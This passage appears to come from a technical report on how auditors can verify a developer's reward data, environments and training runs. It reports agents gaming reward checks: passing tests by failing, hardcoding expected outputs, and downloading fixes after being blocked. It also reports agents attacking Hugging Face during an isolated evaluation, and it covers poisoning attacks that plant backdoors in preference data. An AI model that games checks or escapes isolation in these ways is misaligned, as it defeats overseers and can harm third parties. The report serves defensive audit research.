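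If the auditor has the grader's weights, they can grade the answers again. Suppose the grader passes a borderline answer 90% of the time. Two honest gradings then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 18%, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that the developer forged a grade. The auditor can compare pass rates over many answers, but a developer could still hide a few forged grades among the honest disagreements. For a grader that outputs a score directly, a proof like those in VRMaaS would remove this uncertainty but require much more computation.

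### Closed copies of the live web

Stored copies remove the network calls altogether. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) records and replays web traffic, and uses a language model to write more sites. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) automatically rebuilt 244 websites from real addresses in *WebAnything* and used them for 12,984 tasks. They point out that recorded traffic covers only what somebody captured, and that generated sites can differ from the originals.

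In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, although the evaluation was supposed to isolate them. Incidents like this give developers a reason to keep agents off the live web, but the move to closed copies of websites had begun before the attack. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) appeared in March and *Weblica* in May. *WebHarbor* (2026), which appeared after the attack, cites changing content, bot detection and regional restrictions on live sites as reasons to use offline copies.

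*OpenWebRL* (June 2026) still trained agents directly on live websites. None of this research establishes whether the largest developers changed their practice after July.

A closed copy lets an auditor replay interactions, but its responses no longer come from an outside party. A developer could write "no known interaction" into its copy of the medicines database before committing to it, and every replay would return the false entry. If the developer claims that the copy is faithful, the auditor should ask for web proofs from the time of copying or compare a sample of pages with an independent archive. This comparison is harder for generated sites because they are only meant to resemble the originals. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, for example, describes copies that are meant to preserve how a site works without being identical to it.

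### Attested hardware and independent hosts

Replay shows that a log is consistent with a program, but not that the log was recorded during training. For better evidence of that, the auditor can require the environment to run where the developer cannot alter it, such as on attested hardware. The environment then starts and creates a signing key inside a protected virtual machine. The processor signs a statement that ties this key to a hash of the software, and the environment uses the key to sign each record as it writes it.

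*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how attestation works on AMD's server processors. A separate security processor on the chip measures the machine's starting software and signs the result with a key derived from values set during manufacture. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates. As with attested proxies, the attestation only identifies the software, so a scoring program with a hidden bias would also pass. The attestation covers files that the environment loads later only if the starting software checks their hashes.

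The auditor has to trust AMD to have built the chip without a backdoor, to protect its root keys, and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. The last assumption has already failed once. According to Asad and colleagues, researchers combined firmware flaws to extract the secret behind attestations on the first generation of these chips, which made it possible to forge them. The design also doesn't guarantee that a program can finish. If an episode was going badly, a developer that operates the machine could shut it down before the environment signed its reward.

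The design does not cover physical attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both disclosed in 2025, which place a device between a memory module and its slot. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both to memory encryption that encrypts the same data at the same address to the same bytes. On Intel's versions of the technology, such an attack can expose the signing key and let the attacker forge attestations. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

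An independent host, such as a cloud provider with no stake in the model, can keep the machine so that the developer lacks the access it would need. But the developer might show the auditor an attestation from its own machine and claim that it came from the host. In Sakurai's remedy, the host signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The auditor then checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the certified one, which adds about 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors. Both schemes rely on the host to keep attackers away from its machines.

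An auditor who fully trusts the host does not need attested hardware, because the host can run the environment and sign the logs itself. Attested hardware reduces the auditor's need to trust the host's staff, and it hides the developer's tasks and model outputs from those staff. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors to extend attestation to operations on large models, and this attestation could also cover a model-based grader. It too leaves physical attacks out of scope.

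Moving an environment to an outside host is technically plausible. Zarov and colleagues already reach theirs over a web interface, which they use to send tool calls and manage sessions, but the same company, General Reasoning, trains the model and built the hosting platform.

### Reading the scoring code

If 93 of every 100 pairs of medicines in the stored copy are harmless, a model that always answers "safe" earns an average reward of 0.93 without looking anything up. The records of these answers would all replay exactly, and attested hardware at an independent host would sign them.

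Zarov and colleagues found a real case much like this one. In an environment where agents write graphics software, 93% of the visible tests of one function passed only if the function failed. Programs in which the function always failed got the top three scores, 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest program scored 0.37.

They found it by auditing all 147 of their training environments throughout the run, in rounds of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They extracted every tool result, error and reason a session ended from the logs, then searched for impossible records, such as two final results in one session, and for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did. They made 305 fixes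 to the code of 114 environments.

| Fault | Example | Change | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback revealed the answer | Failed attempts returned the names of all hidden tests | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| The solution was within reach | 519 of 2,698 tasks in one coding set still contained it | Delete later project history and restrict the network | 14 |
| The agent used forbidden help | A server supposedly written in Rust launched one written in Python | Inspect the source and the build before running it | 15 |
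| A constant answer scored well | Printing "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score | Correct the score for chance | 16 |
| Tasks or grades were wrong | Some tasks were impossible to pass | Repair or remove them | 34 |

Agents often found another way to cheat when one was blocked. After Zarov and colleagues removed the solutions from the project history of one environment, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. In another environment, an agent that was supposed to build a compiler stored the correct outputs for the known test programs in a table. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

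One of their remedies for constant answers is a score called Youden's $J$. In the medicine task, let $p$ be the share of harmless pairs that the model correctly calls safe, and $q$ the share of dangerous pairs that it correctly flags. Then

$$J = p + q - 1.$$

Always answering "safe" gives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, tossing a coin also gives 0 on average, and a perfect model gets 1. Multiplying $p$ by $q$ instead rewards a coin toss with 0.25. One of their environments used such a product for cryptographic tests, and they calculated that a guesser would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution.

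An auditor can run simple checks on the scoring program. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires the program to return 0 for a task's starting state and 1 for a reference solution. Zarov and colleagues recommend also submitting empty, constant and always-failing answers, which should score about zero. The medicine task would pass the *UI-Mate* check but fail the second one, because the constant answer "safe" would score too high.

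Such tests would probably miss a rule that a developer had hidden on purpose, such as an extra reward whenever the answer recommends a particular brand. To find it, the auditor has to read the scoring code. But many of the fault types that Zarov and colleagues list showed up in recorded sessions before anyone spotted them in the code, so the auditor should also examine what happened in the highest-scoring sessions.

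Honest developers also produce records that fail replay. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) found that 6.9% of the tasks in one public collection were invalid, most because their starting state failed its check. The developer can remove such tasks before training. But an overloaded server may also return a zero that the training procedure treats as a real grade, and a later rerun may give a different reward.

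Fixing an environment during training complicates the audit further, because an episode from before the fix may get a different score under the corrected code. The developer must therefore commit to every version of an environment and record which one each episode used. The auditor then has to rerun each chosen episode with the version it originally used and read the changes between versions. Otherwise, a developer could add a biased scoring rule for one week of training and remove it before the auditor read the code.

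## Committing to the records and detecting selective use

Even if real raters signed every label, web proofs cover every website reply, and all the environment logs replay correctly, the developer can still mislead an auditor by choosing which of these genuine records to use. How well the auditor can detect such selection depends on when the developer commits to the records.

Suppose a rating company delivers labels throughout March, the developer publishes a commitment to them on 1 April, and training starts the next day. The auditor can then compare the run with a fixed set of records to see whether it used all of them and nothing else. But the commitment doesn't show whether the developer discarded any labels in March. To check that, the auditor would need evidence recorded when the labels were collected.

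### Training transcripts

A full proof of training would show that the run used the committed records, but such proofs are still impractical for large language models. Methods that need less compute check only parts of the run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed an early one, in which the developer gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor can retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results, but retraining every segment would take as much compute as the original run.

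For the other segments, the auditor can use the fact that a model remembers data best just after training on them. For a record $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues measure this by

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out data} - \text{loss on } d,$$

and look at how much $M$ rises between the checkpoints before and after the segment that contains $d$. If the developer secretly skipped some records, their values should rise no more than those of held-out records. By definition, a tenth of the held-out records are in the bottom tenth of rises. If only 3% of the segment's records fall in that range, the developer can have skipped at most about 30% of the segment, because a tenth of the skipped records would end up there.

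The main tests used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues simulated skipping 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment, and reported that the test consistently separated honest segments from those with even small omissions. A high value is a reason to retrain the segment but doesn't prove cheating, because the test gives only an upper limit. Checking 1% of the records takes about 1.3% of the original training computation.

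Secret additions are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know which records to test. Extra data push the weights further than usual, and the jump was visible when one segment received 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more of a different kind. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

The method computes the data order from a hash of the whole dataset to stop a developer from arranging records to steer the weights, so changing one record reshuffles all the records. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts don't exist until training is under way, and Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply there. A fixed set of preference labels for training a reward model would suit the protocol better, although their experiments cover only language models. The auditor also needs access to the data and the weights, which a developer may refuse.

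### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a faster method that keeps more of this material private. While the model trains, a program called an attestor adds a record of every weight update to a chain. Each record contains short fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. It also contains a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a single-use key.

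Once the fingerprints are fixed, a pseudorandom number determines whether the attestor replays the step. In the tests, the attestor replayed 1% of steps. In a replay, it runs the declared update again on the saved inputs and compares the results. The developer learns which steps the attestor will replay only when it is too late to change them.

The weight fingerprint has to be fast, because the attestor computes it at every step. It multiplies each row of weights by a few fixed vectors and hashes the results. For example, multiplying a row with the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 by the single vector $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ gives 5. Changing any one weight changes the product, so keeping it at 5 requires changing at least two, such as by adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. With $\ell$ vectors, a change that leaves the fingerprint the same has to affect at least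 $\ell + 1$ weights in the row, which makes it easier to find by checking random weights.

The fingerprint of the data includes a hash of every stretch of text of a fixed length. To check whether the model trained on a particular text, an auditor hashes it the same way and looks for the result in the chain. A match indicates that the model trained on the text, and if the chain is complete, the lack of a match indicates that it didn't. An auditor could use such queries to look for committed records that the run skipped, and hashes in the chain that match no committed record would point to added data. For reward data, the hashed text would have to include the reward, because otherwise two records with the same answer but different rewards would be indistinguishable.

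Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Even with only 1% of steps replayed, the system detected nearly all data substitutions large enough to count as effective poisoning in earlier research. But a developer may need to falsify only a few steps, since ten steps with large batches could include thousands of rewards. If each false step has a 1% chance of being detected, the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.7% for 500 false steps and 90% for ten.

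The attestor runs on the developer's own machine, and its security depends on obfuscation, scrambling the program to prevent anyone from extracting its keys or altering it unnoticed. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent try for eight hours to produce a valid chain for a model trained on undeclared data, and it failed. They acknowledge this was not a professional security audit. A large developer could put far more effort into an attack. Liu and Sharma say a zero-knowledge virtual machine could replace the obfuscated program, but they chose obfuscation for speed.

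All the reported runs are ordinary language-model training, without reinforcement learning. The method works in principle for any update that depends only on the weights, the optimiser's state and the supplied data. A GRPO update qualifies if the rollouts and rewards count as data. The chain would then show which rewards the run used, but not whether they were genuine.

### Quotas and provable sampling

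A developer can commit to every label and still favour some of them during training. Suppose it has 5,000 labels for answer A and 5,000 for answer B, and uses each A label twice as often as each B label. This has roughly the same effect on the model as discarding half of the B labels, yet every committed label appears in the run.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a provable sampler. In its public mode, a shared seed determines each batch, so the auditor can work out which records should be in it. In its private mode, the developer proves in zero knowledge that each batch came from the committed dataset, without revealing the records' positions. As in zkLoRA, training adjusts only small added matrices, which keeps the proofs manageable.

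The circuit can also enforce quotas. For each category $b$ and each pass through the data, it checks that

$$\text{number of records used from category } b \;\le\; \gamma_b,$$

where $\gamma_b$ is a limit set in advance. A developer could promise that AI models wrote at most 2,000 of the 10,000 labels used in each pass, and using one more would make the proof fail. The quotas are upper limits, but if the total is fixed at 10,000, this one also guarantees at least 8,000 human labels. The developer supplies the category of each record, however, and it could file AI-written labels as human ones. The quota is only as reliable as the evidence for the categories, such as raters' signatures.

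Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step and a final check of under 0.2 seconds. They only outline a version for training directly on preference labels. The preprint also contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, which is a reason to treat the figures cautiously until someone reproduces them.

### Data forging

Different data can produce the same weights. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the average of the targets in a batch. A batch with targets 2 and 4 moves the number to 0.3, and so does a batch with targets 1 and 5. A developer that trained on the first batch could show an auditor the second, and the auditor would still get 0.3 when replaying the step.

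Researchers call this data forging. In a real network, a forger has to match millions of weights, so published attacks produce only a close match. One kind of attack draws many random batches from data the developer is willing to show, computes the update from each, and keeps the batch whose update is closest to the real one. Auditors usually have to allow small differences because different processors add numbers in different orders and round differently. The forger claims that the remaining error is rounding noise.

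In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the noise by training four kinds of network on tables, images and text, then recomputing the runs ten times on the same and different hardware. The errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger than the noise, so an auditor who sets the tolerance from the measured noise would catch them.

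Exact forging may also be hard. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues write it as a system of equations that can have infinitely many solutions, but a solution is useful only if it consists of valid data, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding such a solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. Their largest network had 5.7 million parameters, and better attacks may appear.

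This gives little assurance about recorded rewards, because some exact forgeries are trivial under GRPO. A group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal, whether they are all 0 or all 1. A developer could therefore record complete failures as complete successes, raising its reported success rate, and still pass an exact replay of every weight update. Detecting this would require evidence about the rewards themselves.

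*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a user cannot tell from a model's weights alone whether the developer removed the influence of their data. The auditor therefore needs a record of what went into training. Forging is also harder if the developer commits to that record before training, because a forger needs to choose substitute records after seeing the real updates. The forger cannot do this if the dataset is already fixed and a public seed determines the order.

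### Misleading sets of genuine labels

All these methods take the committed set as given. To see what a developer can do before that point, suppose 10,000 raters each compare a cautious answer A with a reckless answer B, and they split evenly. The developer discards 40% of the labels for B and commits to the rest. That leaves 5,000 labels for A and 3,000 for B, so A now wins 62.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward that best fits the labels is

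$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{5000}{3000} \approx 0.51,$$

compared with $\ln(5000/5000) = 0$ for the full set. Each of the 8,000 labels has a valid signature from a real person, and the run uses all of them. Nothing in the set distinguishes it from honest data on a question where 62.5% of raters prefer A. The same method could of course favour the reckless answer.

Repeated questions make selection even more effective. Suppose only 30% of raters favour a certain response. The developer asks five raters about it and keeps one favourable answer if it gets any. This succeeds with probability

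$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If the developer does this for many similar questions, and keeps an unfavourable answer only when there is no favourable one, the response wins about 83% of the committed comparisons. The fitted difference in reward rises from −0.85 to 1.60, so the reward model learns the opposite of what most raters think. The developer pays for five times as many labels as it uses, or fewer if it stops asking once it gets the answer it wants.

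A developer can also bias the result without discarding any labels, by choosing when to stop collecting them. Suppose raters are evenly split between A and B, and the developer stops as soon as A is ahead by 100 labels. The developer has about a 32% chance of reaching that lead within the first 10,000 labels, twice the chance that A would be ahead by at least 100 after exactly 10,000. Counting the labels would not reveal this, because none are missing.

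Developers often publish model cards, which describe a model and how they made it, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that an auditor cannot assume this self-reported information is accurate if the publisher is malicious. The auditor needs commitments made earlier in the process, and the earlier the developer makes them, the fewer chances it has to select which records to use.

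| Time of the commitment | What the developer can no longer do unnoticed | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Change the records between audits | Choose records to suit the finished model |
| After collection, before training | Choose records to suit the finished model | Discard labels because of their content |
| As each answer arrives | Delete an answer after comparing it with later ones | Withhold an answer after reading it |
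| Before each question appears | Hide that it asked the question | Choose the next question, or stop, because of earlier answers |
| Before the first question | Depart from the published plan | Publish a biased plan, or run a secret trial first |

### Plans, serial numbers and logs

A collection plan states how the developer will choose the prompts, how many raters will judge each one, which companies will recruit the raters, when collection will end and which labels the developer may exclude. Publishing the plan before collection starts rules out the stopping trick, because the auditor can see that the developer was supposed to collect 10,000 labels. If the plan contains trade secrets, the developer can publish a commitment to it instead. But because a commitment hides its contents, a developer could publish fifty commitments to different plans and open the one that fits its data. To prevent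 this, the auditor should have an independent registry accept only one plan per project and mark later changes as amendments.

A plan states what should happen, and the rating company can help show what did happen. It gives every task a serial number when a rater opens it, and signs the totals for each batch. The auditor then checks that

$$\text{issued} = \text{used in training} + \text{excluded under the plan} + \text{unanswered}.$$

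In the first example, the company issued 10,000 serial numbers and the developer used 8,000. The totals don't match unless the plan allows the other 2,000 to be excluded or the raters didn't answer those questions. In the second example, the five questions about one response have five serial numbers, even if the developer keeps only one answer.

The company could run a second, unreported series of numbers for the developer, or the developer could hire another company that the plan does not mention. Invoices and payroll records would probably show the extra work. Raters can provide another check if the app gives them a signed receipt for each judgement. If a fifth of the labels are missing from the committed set, there is only about a 1% chance that 20 randomly chosen receipts would all match labels in it. The developer can defeat this check if it knows in advance which raters will hand over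 their receipts.

The company can commit to the order of events by sending a hash of each record to an append-only log run by someone else. The log's operator puts the hashes into a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. For any two roots, the operator can prove that the later tree contains the whole earlier one with new entries only at the end. Deleting or changing an old entry would make this proof fail. The operator could still show different trees to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they receive.

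An append-only log preserves only what is put into it, so a developer that receives the labels first can read each one before deciding whether to log it. The app should therefore make one log entry when it shows the question and another, straight from the rater's device, when the rater answers. If the developer suppresses an answer, the question's entry stays unmatched. Some unmatched entries are normal, because raters lose their connection or give up, but the auditor can check whether they are unusually common for some kinds of question.

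The same bookkeeping works for live environments. VET doesn't detect a host that suppresses results, but a proxy that numbers every web session could give the auditor a total to compare with the developer's records. An independent host could also log every episode when it starts, so the developer could not hide a bad result by shutting the machine down.

### Assignment by public randomness

Even with a full set of labels, a developer could send questions about medicines to the raters most likely to give the answer it wants. A public source of randomness can prevent this. Such a source, often called a beacon, publishes a random value at a fixed time, and nobody can predict the value beforehand. The registry first fixes the plan, the list of questions and the list of raters. After the beacon publishes its value $v$, the app assigns question number $q$ to rater

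$$H(v \,\|\, q) \bmod n,$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $n$ is the number of raters. The auditor can repeat the calculation for every question. The app can determine the order of the responses on the screen in a similar way.

The developer can still influence who gets onto the list of raters, and raters can decline questions they dislike. If people who prefer cautious answers decline medical questions more often, the remaining labels will favour reckless answers even if nobody cheats. The log should record refusals, and the plan should specify who gets a declined question next. The developer must also be unable to register several lists and then use the one with the draw it likes best.

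### An independent list of authorised records

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a Delft University of Technology master's thesis unrelated to *Training Witnesses*, combines a proof of training with a list that another party controls. In its example, a bank suspects a financial company of training a model on stolen customer records and wants to show this to an auditor without disclosing the records.

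Before training, the bank commits to its list of records, and the company commits to its training data. Each record has a 48-byte key computed from its contents by a fixed rule, so both parties can derive the same key independently. For every record in the company's dataset, the bank proves whether its key is on the list, revealing nothing else about the list. The company separately proves that it carried out the training steps correctly.

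For reward data, the rating company could take the bank's place and commit to every label its raters gave. The auditor would then learn whether the developer added labels that are not on the list. Detecting omissions takes another step, because a developer that uses only 8,000 of the genuine labels still passes all 8,000 membership checks. The proofs hide the list's length, so the rating company would also have to sign the total number of labels. The auditor could then compare that total with the number of different labels in the training set.

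The company commits to its data table twice, once column by column and once row by row. The proof of training uses the column commitments and the membership checks use the row commitments, but Sharma acknowledges that nothing in the design forces the two to contain the same data. A cheating company could train on one dataset and present another for the membership checks. Sharma outlines a proof that would link the commitments by comparing them at a random position, and makes it the first priority for future work.

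Because keys are computed in a fixed way, publishing them can reveal private preference labels. Someone who knows the two responses and the other fields can compute the key for each of the two possible choices and see which key the developer published. Sharma notes this weakness for data with few possible values. Including the rater's signature in the record would probably solve it, because an outsider cannot guess a signature.

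Sharma tested the system on linear and logistic regression, using at most 256 rows of credit-card data with 23 features. Proving a training step took up to about 3 seconds. The membership checks are closer to practical use because each record takes 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes, regardless of the dataset's size. At that rate, a million labels would take about 75 minutes and produce 20 gigabytes of proofs.

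### Filters that the developer declares

Developers have good reasons to leave some records out of training. They remove duplicates, labels from raters who fail attention checks, episodes cut short by a server fault and, when they use DAPO, groups of rollouts that all received the same reward. A rater may also ask for their data to be erased, in which case the developer can delete the record while the log keeps its hash. The auditor should therefore check whether the developer followed a rule it declared in advance, rather than whether it used every record.

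If the rule is a program, the developer can prove that it did. It commits to all 10,000 labels before filtering, and the circuit computes a value $f_i$ for each one, equal to 1 if the label passes and 0 if it doesn't. The circuit then checks that

$$f_i = F(\text{record}_i) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{number of labels used} = \sum_i f_i,$$

where $F$ is the declared rule, and that the training set contains exactly the labels with $f_i = 1$. For DAPO, the circuit would check that the rewards in each discarded group really were equal. The manifest of Akgül and colleagues has a place for such eligibility rules, and an outside party can record its hash before training begins.

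A rule that looks neutral can still bias the data. Suppose the developer excludes every label that took less than ten seconds, supposedly to remove careless work. If 40% of the labels for B were that fast and none of the labels for A were, the filter removes 2,000 labels for B and produces the same result as the first example. The developer can prove that it applied the filter correctly, and it may not have known about the effect. The auditor should therefore ask for the result before and after filtering. The same circuit can prove that A won 50% of the original comparisons and 62.5% of the remaining ones without revealing any label.

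The timing of the declaration also matters, because a developer that has already seen the labels can try twenty reasonable-sounding filters and declare the one that gives the result it wants. If it has to declare the filter before collecting the labels, it can only guess which one will help.

Some quality checks can't be written as a program because they depend on a person's judgment. For example, a reviewer may reject a label because its written explanation makes no sense. The circuit cannot compute that decision, so the developer supplies it as another record. The reviewer can sign the record and give a reason, ideally without seeing which answer the rater chose. An auditor could then give some of the rejected labels to another reviewer.

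### Discarded training runs

A developer that accounts for every label can still leave out some of the models it trained on them. Developers routinely train several versions with different settings or random seeds, and abandon some because of hardware faults or poor results. Suppose a model trained on the committed labels has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer trains 20 and shows the auditor the best one, that model has a 64% chance of passing ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), and its training records can still be complete and correct.

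Choi and colleagues deliberately allow several runs on the same data. The seed in their protocol depends on the dataset and on a 32-bit number the developer chooses, so about 4.3 billion different runs are possible. This is convenient for research, but it also gives a dishonest developer many chances to find a run that suits it.

Liu and Sharma propose a stricter rule: the auditor registers one attempt for each nonce, a number meant to be used only once, and rejects the attempt if the developer aborts it. Otherwise, a cheater could repeat a run until the attestor happened to replay none of the false steps. They estimate that, with 1% of steps replayed, this would take about 100 full training runs on average. That is right only if a run has about 460 false steps. With 100 false steps, a run passes 37% of the time, so the cheater would need fewer than three attempts on average. The registration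 rule therefore matters more than their estimate suggests. It is also hard on honest developers, because a hardware fault may stop a large run.

Registration doesn't stop a developer from rehearsing in private. The developer could train 20 models, pick the best, and then register a run with the same seed to get the same model again. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because it affects which steps the attestor replays but not the outcome of training. To make rehearsals less useful, the auditor could require the developer to take the training seed from a beacon value published after registration. The developer could then learn from rehearsals which settings tend to work, but not which seed will give a lucky result.

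The auditor could also keep a register of each run's data commitment, settings, start time, final weight hash, and reason for ending. Comparing the register with the computing time used on the developer's machines could reveal large unregistered runs. The network monitoring that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would help with this, as long as the developer trains on the monitored machines. Training a reward model takes much less computation, so a developer could more easily hide many attempts among its other work or run them on rented machines.

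Labels can also go missing when a developer abandons a run. Raters often judge answers from the model currently in training, so a developer may collect new labels for each run. If it abandons a run because the raters disliked the model's answers, their unfavourable labels will be missing from the final dataset, even though the developer removed none from the runs it kept. The rating company's totals should therefore cover the whole project, with every serial number assigned to a run, including the abandoned ones.

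## Auditing a sample of reward records

Even a complete and unaltered set of records can describe events that never took place. To check, an auditor has to trace the records to the people, servers and programs that produced them. Tracing a million labels would take years, so the auditor traces a random sample of a few hundred or a few thousand records.

### Drawing and tracing the records

The developer has to commit to all its records before the auditor draws a sample. The commitment should also cover the evidence behind each record, such as the payment reference, the session log or the web proof. Otherwise, the developer could fabricate evidence for only the records the auditor selects. After the commitment, the auditor waits for a public beacon's next random value and uses it to pick the records, with the same hash calculation that can assign questions to raters.

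*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol, ZkAudit, that can do without a beacon by taking the random bits that set the order of the training data from the Merkle root of the data itself. An audit sample should not be chosen this way, because the developer can keep changing one of the random values mixed into its records and recomputing the root until the resulting sample contains no fabricated records. If each sample has a 5% chance of missing them all, this takes about twenty attempts on average.

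After the auditor draws the record numbers, the developer opens those records and supplies the hashes that link them to the root. The auditor then looks for evidence that the developer does not control.

| Record | Where the auditor looks | Signs of fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | The rater, reached through the independent registrar, and the bank that paid the rater | Nobody answers, the person never worked on the project, or no payment matches the session |
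| Web reply | The session kept or signed by the notary or proxy | No such session, or different contents |
| Environment log | A rerun of the committed program | A different observation or reward |
| Reward-model score | A recalculation from the committed weights | A different score |

The interview with the rater mainly checks whether a real person holds the signing key. Someone who has compared 5,000 pairs of answers will not remember item 17 of session 48, but they can say whether they worked that afternoon, what kind of questions they saw and what the instructions told them to prefer. The auditor therefore has to rely on the signature on the label to show which answer they chose.

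### How many records to check

Let $f$ be the share of committed records that are fabricated, and $s$ the chance that a check exposes a fabricated record once it is in the sample. A randomly drawn record is fabricated and exposed with probability $fs$, so it passes with probability $1 - fs$. All $n$ records pass with probability $(1 - fs)^n$, and the auditor finds at least one fabricated record with probability

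$$1 - (1 - fs)^n.$$

To reach 95%, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - fs)$. The table gives the sample sizes for perfect checks and for checks that expose half of the fabricated records sampled.

| Fabricated share $f$ | Records needed, $s = 1$ | Records needed, $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 1,996 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many records the developer has. An auditor who traces 299 labels and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that less than 1% are fabricated, whether the developer committed to a hundred thousand labels or a hundred million. But 1% of a hundred million is a million, so the larger set could still contain hundreds of thousands of fabricated labels even if the sample is clean.

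The auditor can estimate $s$ in a trial. A separate team mixes 100 invented labels, with forged paperwork, into genuine ones, and the auditor's staff try to find them. If they catch 50, $s$ is probably between 40% and 60% for forgeries of that quality. A developer with a helper inside the rating company could probably make better forgeries.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, which may be wrong. If $s$ is 0.5 because half of the forged labels have flawed paperwork, 598 checks find 1% fabrication with 95% probability, as in the table. But $s$ is also 0.5 if the paperwork depends on one corrupt payroll clerk, who has a 50% chance of fooling the auditor every time and a 50% chance of being found out at the first forged label. The auditor's chance of detection then cannot exceed 50%, however large the sample. In that case, using several kinds of evidence, such as bank records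 as well as interviews, helps more than a larger sample.

Genuine records can also fail checks because raters move house, close accounts or refuse to talk. If the auditor cannot trace 2% of genuine labels, a sample of 299 will contain about six untraceable ones even when the developer is honest. The auditor would need a sample of about 2,700 to distinguish this case from one where another 1% of labels are fabricated, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. Investigating the six until each is explained may take less work.

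A developer that cares about one topic will forge labels on that topic. Suppose 10,000 of a million labels concern medicines and the developer fabricates 2,000 of those. The forgeries make up only 0.2% of the whole set, so a sample of 299 labels from it has a 45% chance of containing at least one. A sample of 14 medicine labels has a chance of about 96%. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for every topic on which the developer makes a claim. The auditor should also sort the labels into topics itself, because the developer could file forged medicine labels under another topic, such as cooking.

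### Choosing the share that matters

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change the finished model, suggests that even a small share of fabricated records can matter. *SAFER* (2025), a study of how reward models represent safety, summarises two results from 2024. Pathmanathan and colleagues worked with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They planted harmful backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data. Wu and colleagues manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels.

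*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment called RankPoison, in which a hostile annotator reversed labels so that the trained model gave unusually long answers whenever a prompt started with a certain word. Standard evaluations can miss this because the model behaves normally on every other prompt.

The same paper reports that tests with PoisonBench, a benchmark covering a range of models, showed a log-linear relation between the poisoned share and the effect on the model. On the usual reading of that term, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% increases the effect as much as raising it from 1% to 10%. An auditor who lowers the tolerated share from 1% to 0.5% would therefore reduce the possible harm by less than half. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), Rando and Tramèr found that larger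 models are not inherently more resilient and often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

All these attackers chose their labels deliberately, and the same number of random errors would presumably have much less effect. But the attackers could only reverse labels in a fixed dataset, a restriction that a developer doesn't face. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that such an attacker cannot generate new comparisons, and that the effect of the reversals on the model is indirect and hard to predict. A developer can invent the prompts, answers and labels, and train test models until it gets the effect it wants.

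The right $f$ therefore depends on the claim. If a developer says that people wrote at least 95% of its labels, the auditor can set $f$ at 5% and trace 59 to 119 records. If the worry is that fabricated labels gave the model a hidden behaviour, 0.3% is about the largest share to tolerate, which means tracing roughly 1,000 to 2,000 records. Setting $f$ at 0.1% leaves some margin but raises the sample to 3,000 to 6,000. Sampling soon becomes impractical below that, since finding a hundred fabricated labels in a million would take a sample of about 30,000, even with perfect checks.

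### Rating the same comparisons again

Tracing needs the cooperation of raters and banks. An auditor without their cooperation could hire new raters, show them a random sample of the recorded comparisons, and see how often they agree with the recorded choices. This check is limited because honest raters often disagree.

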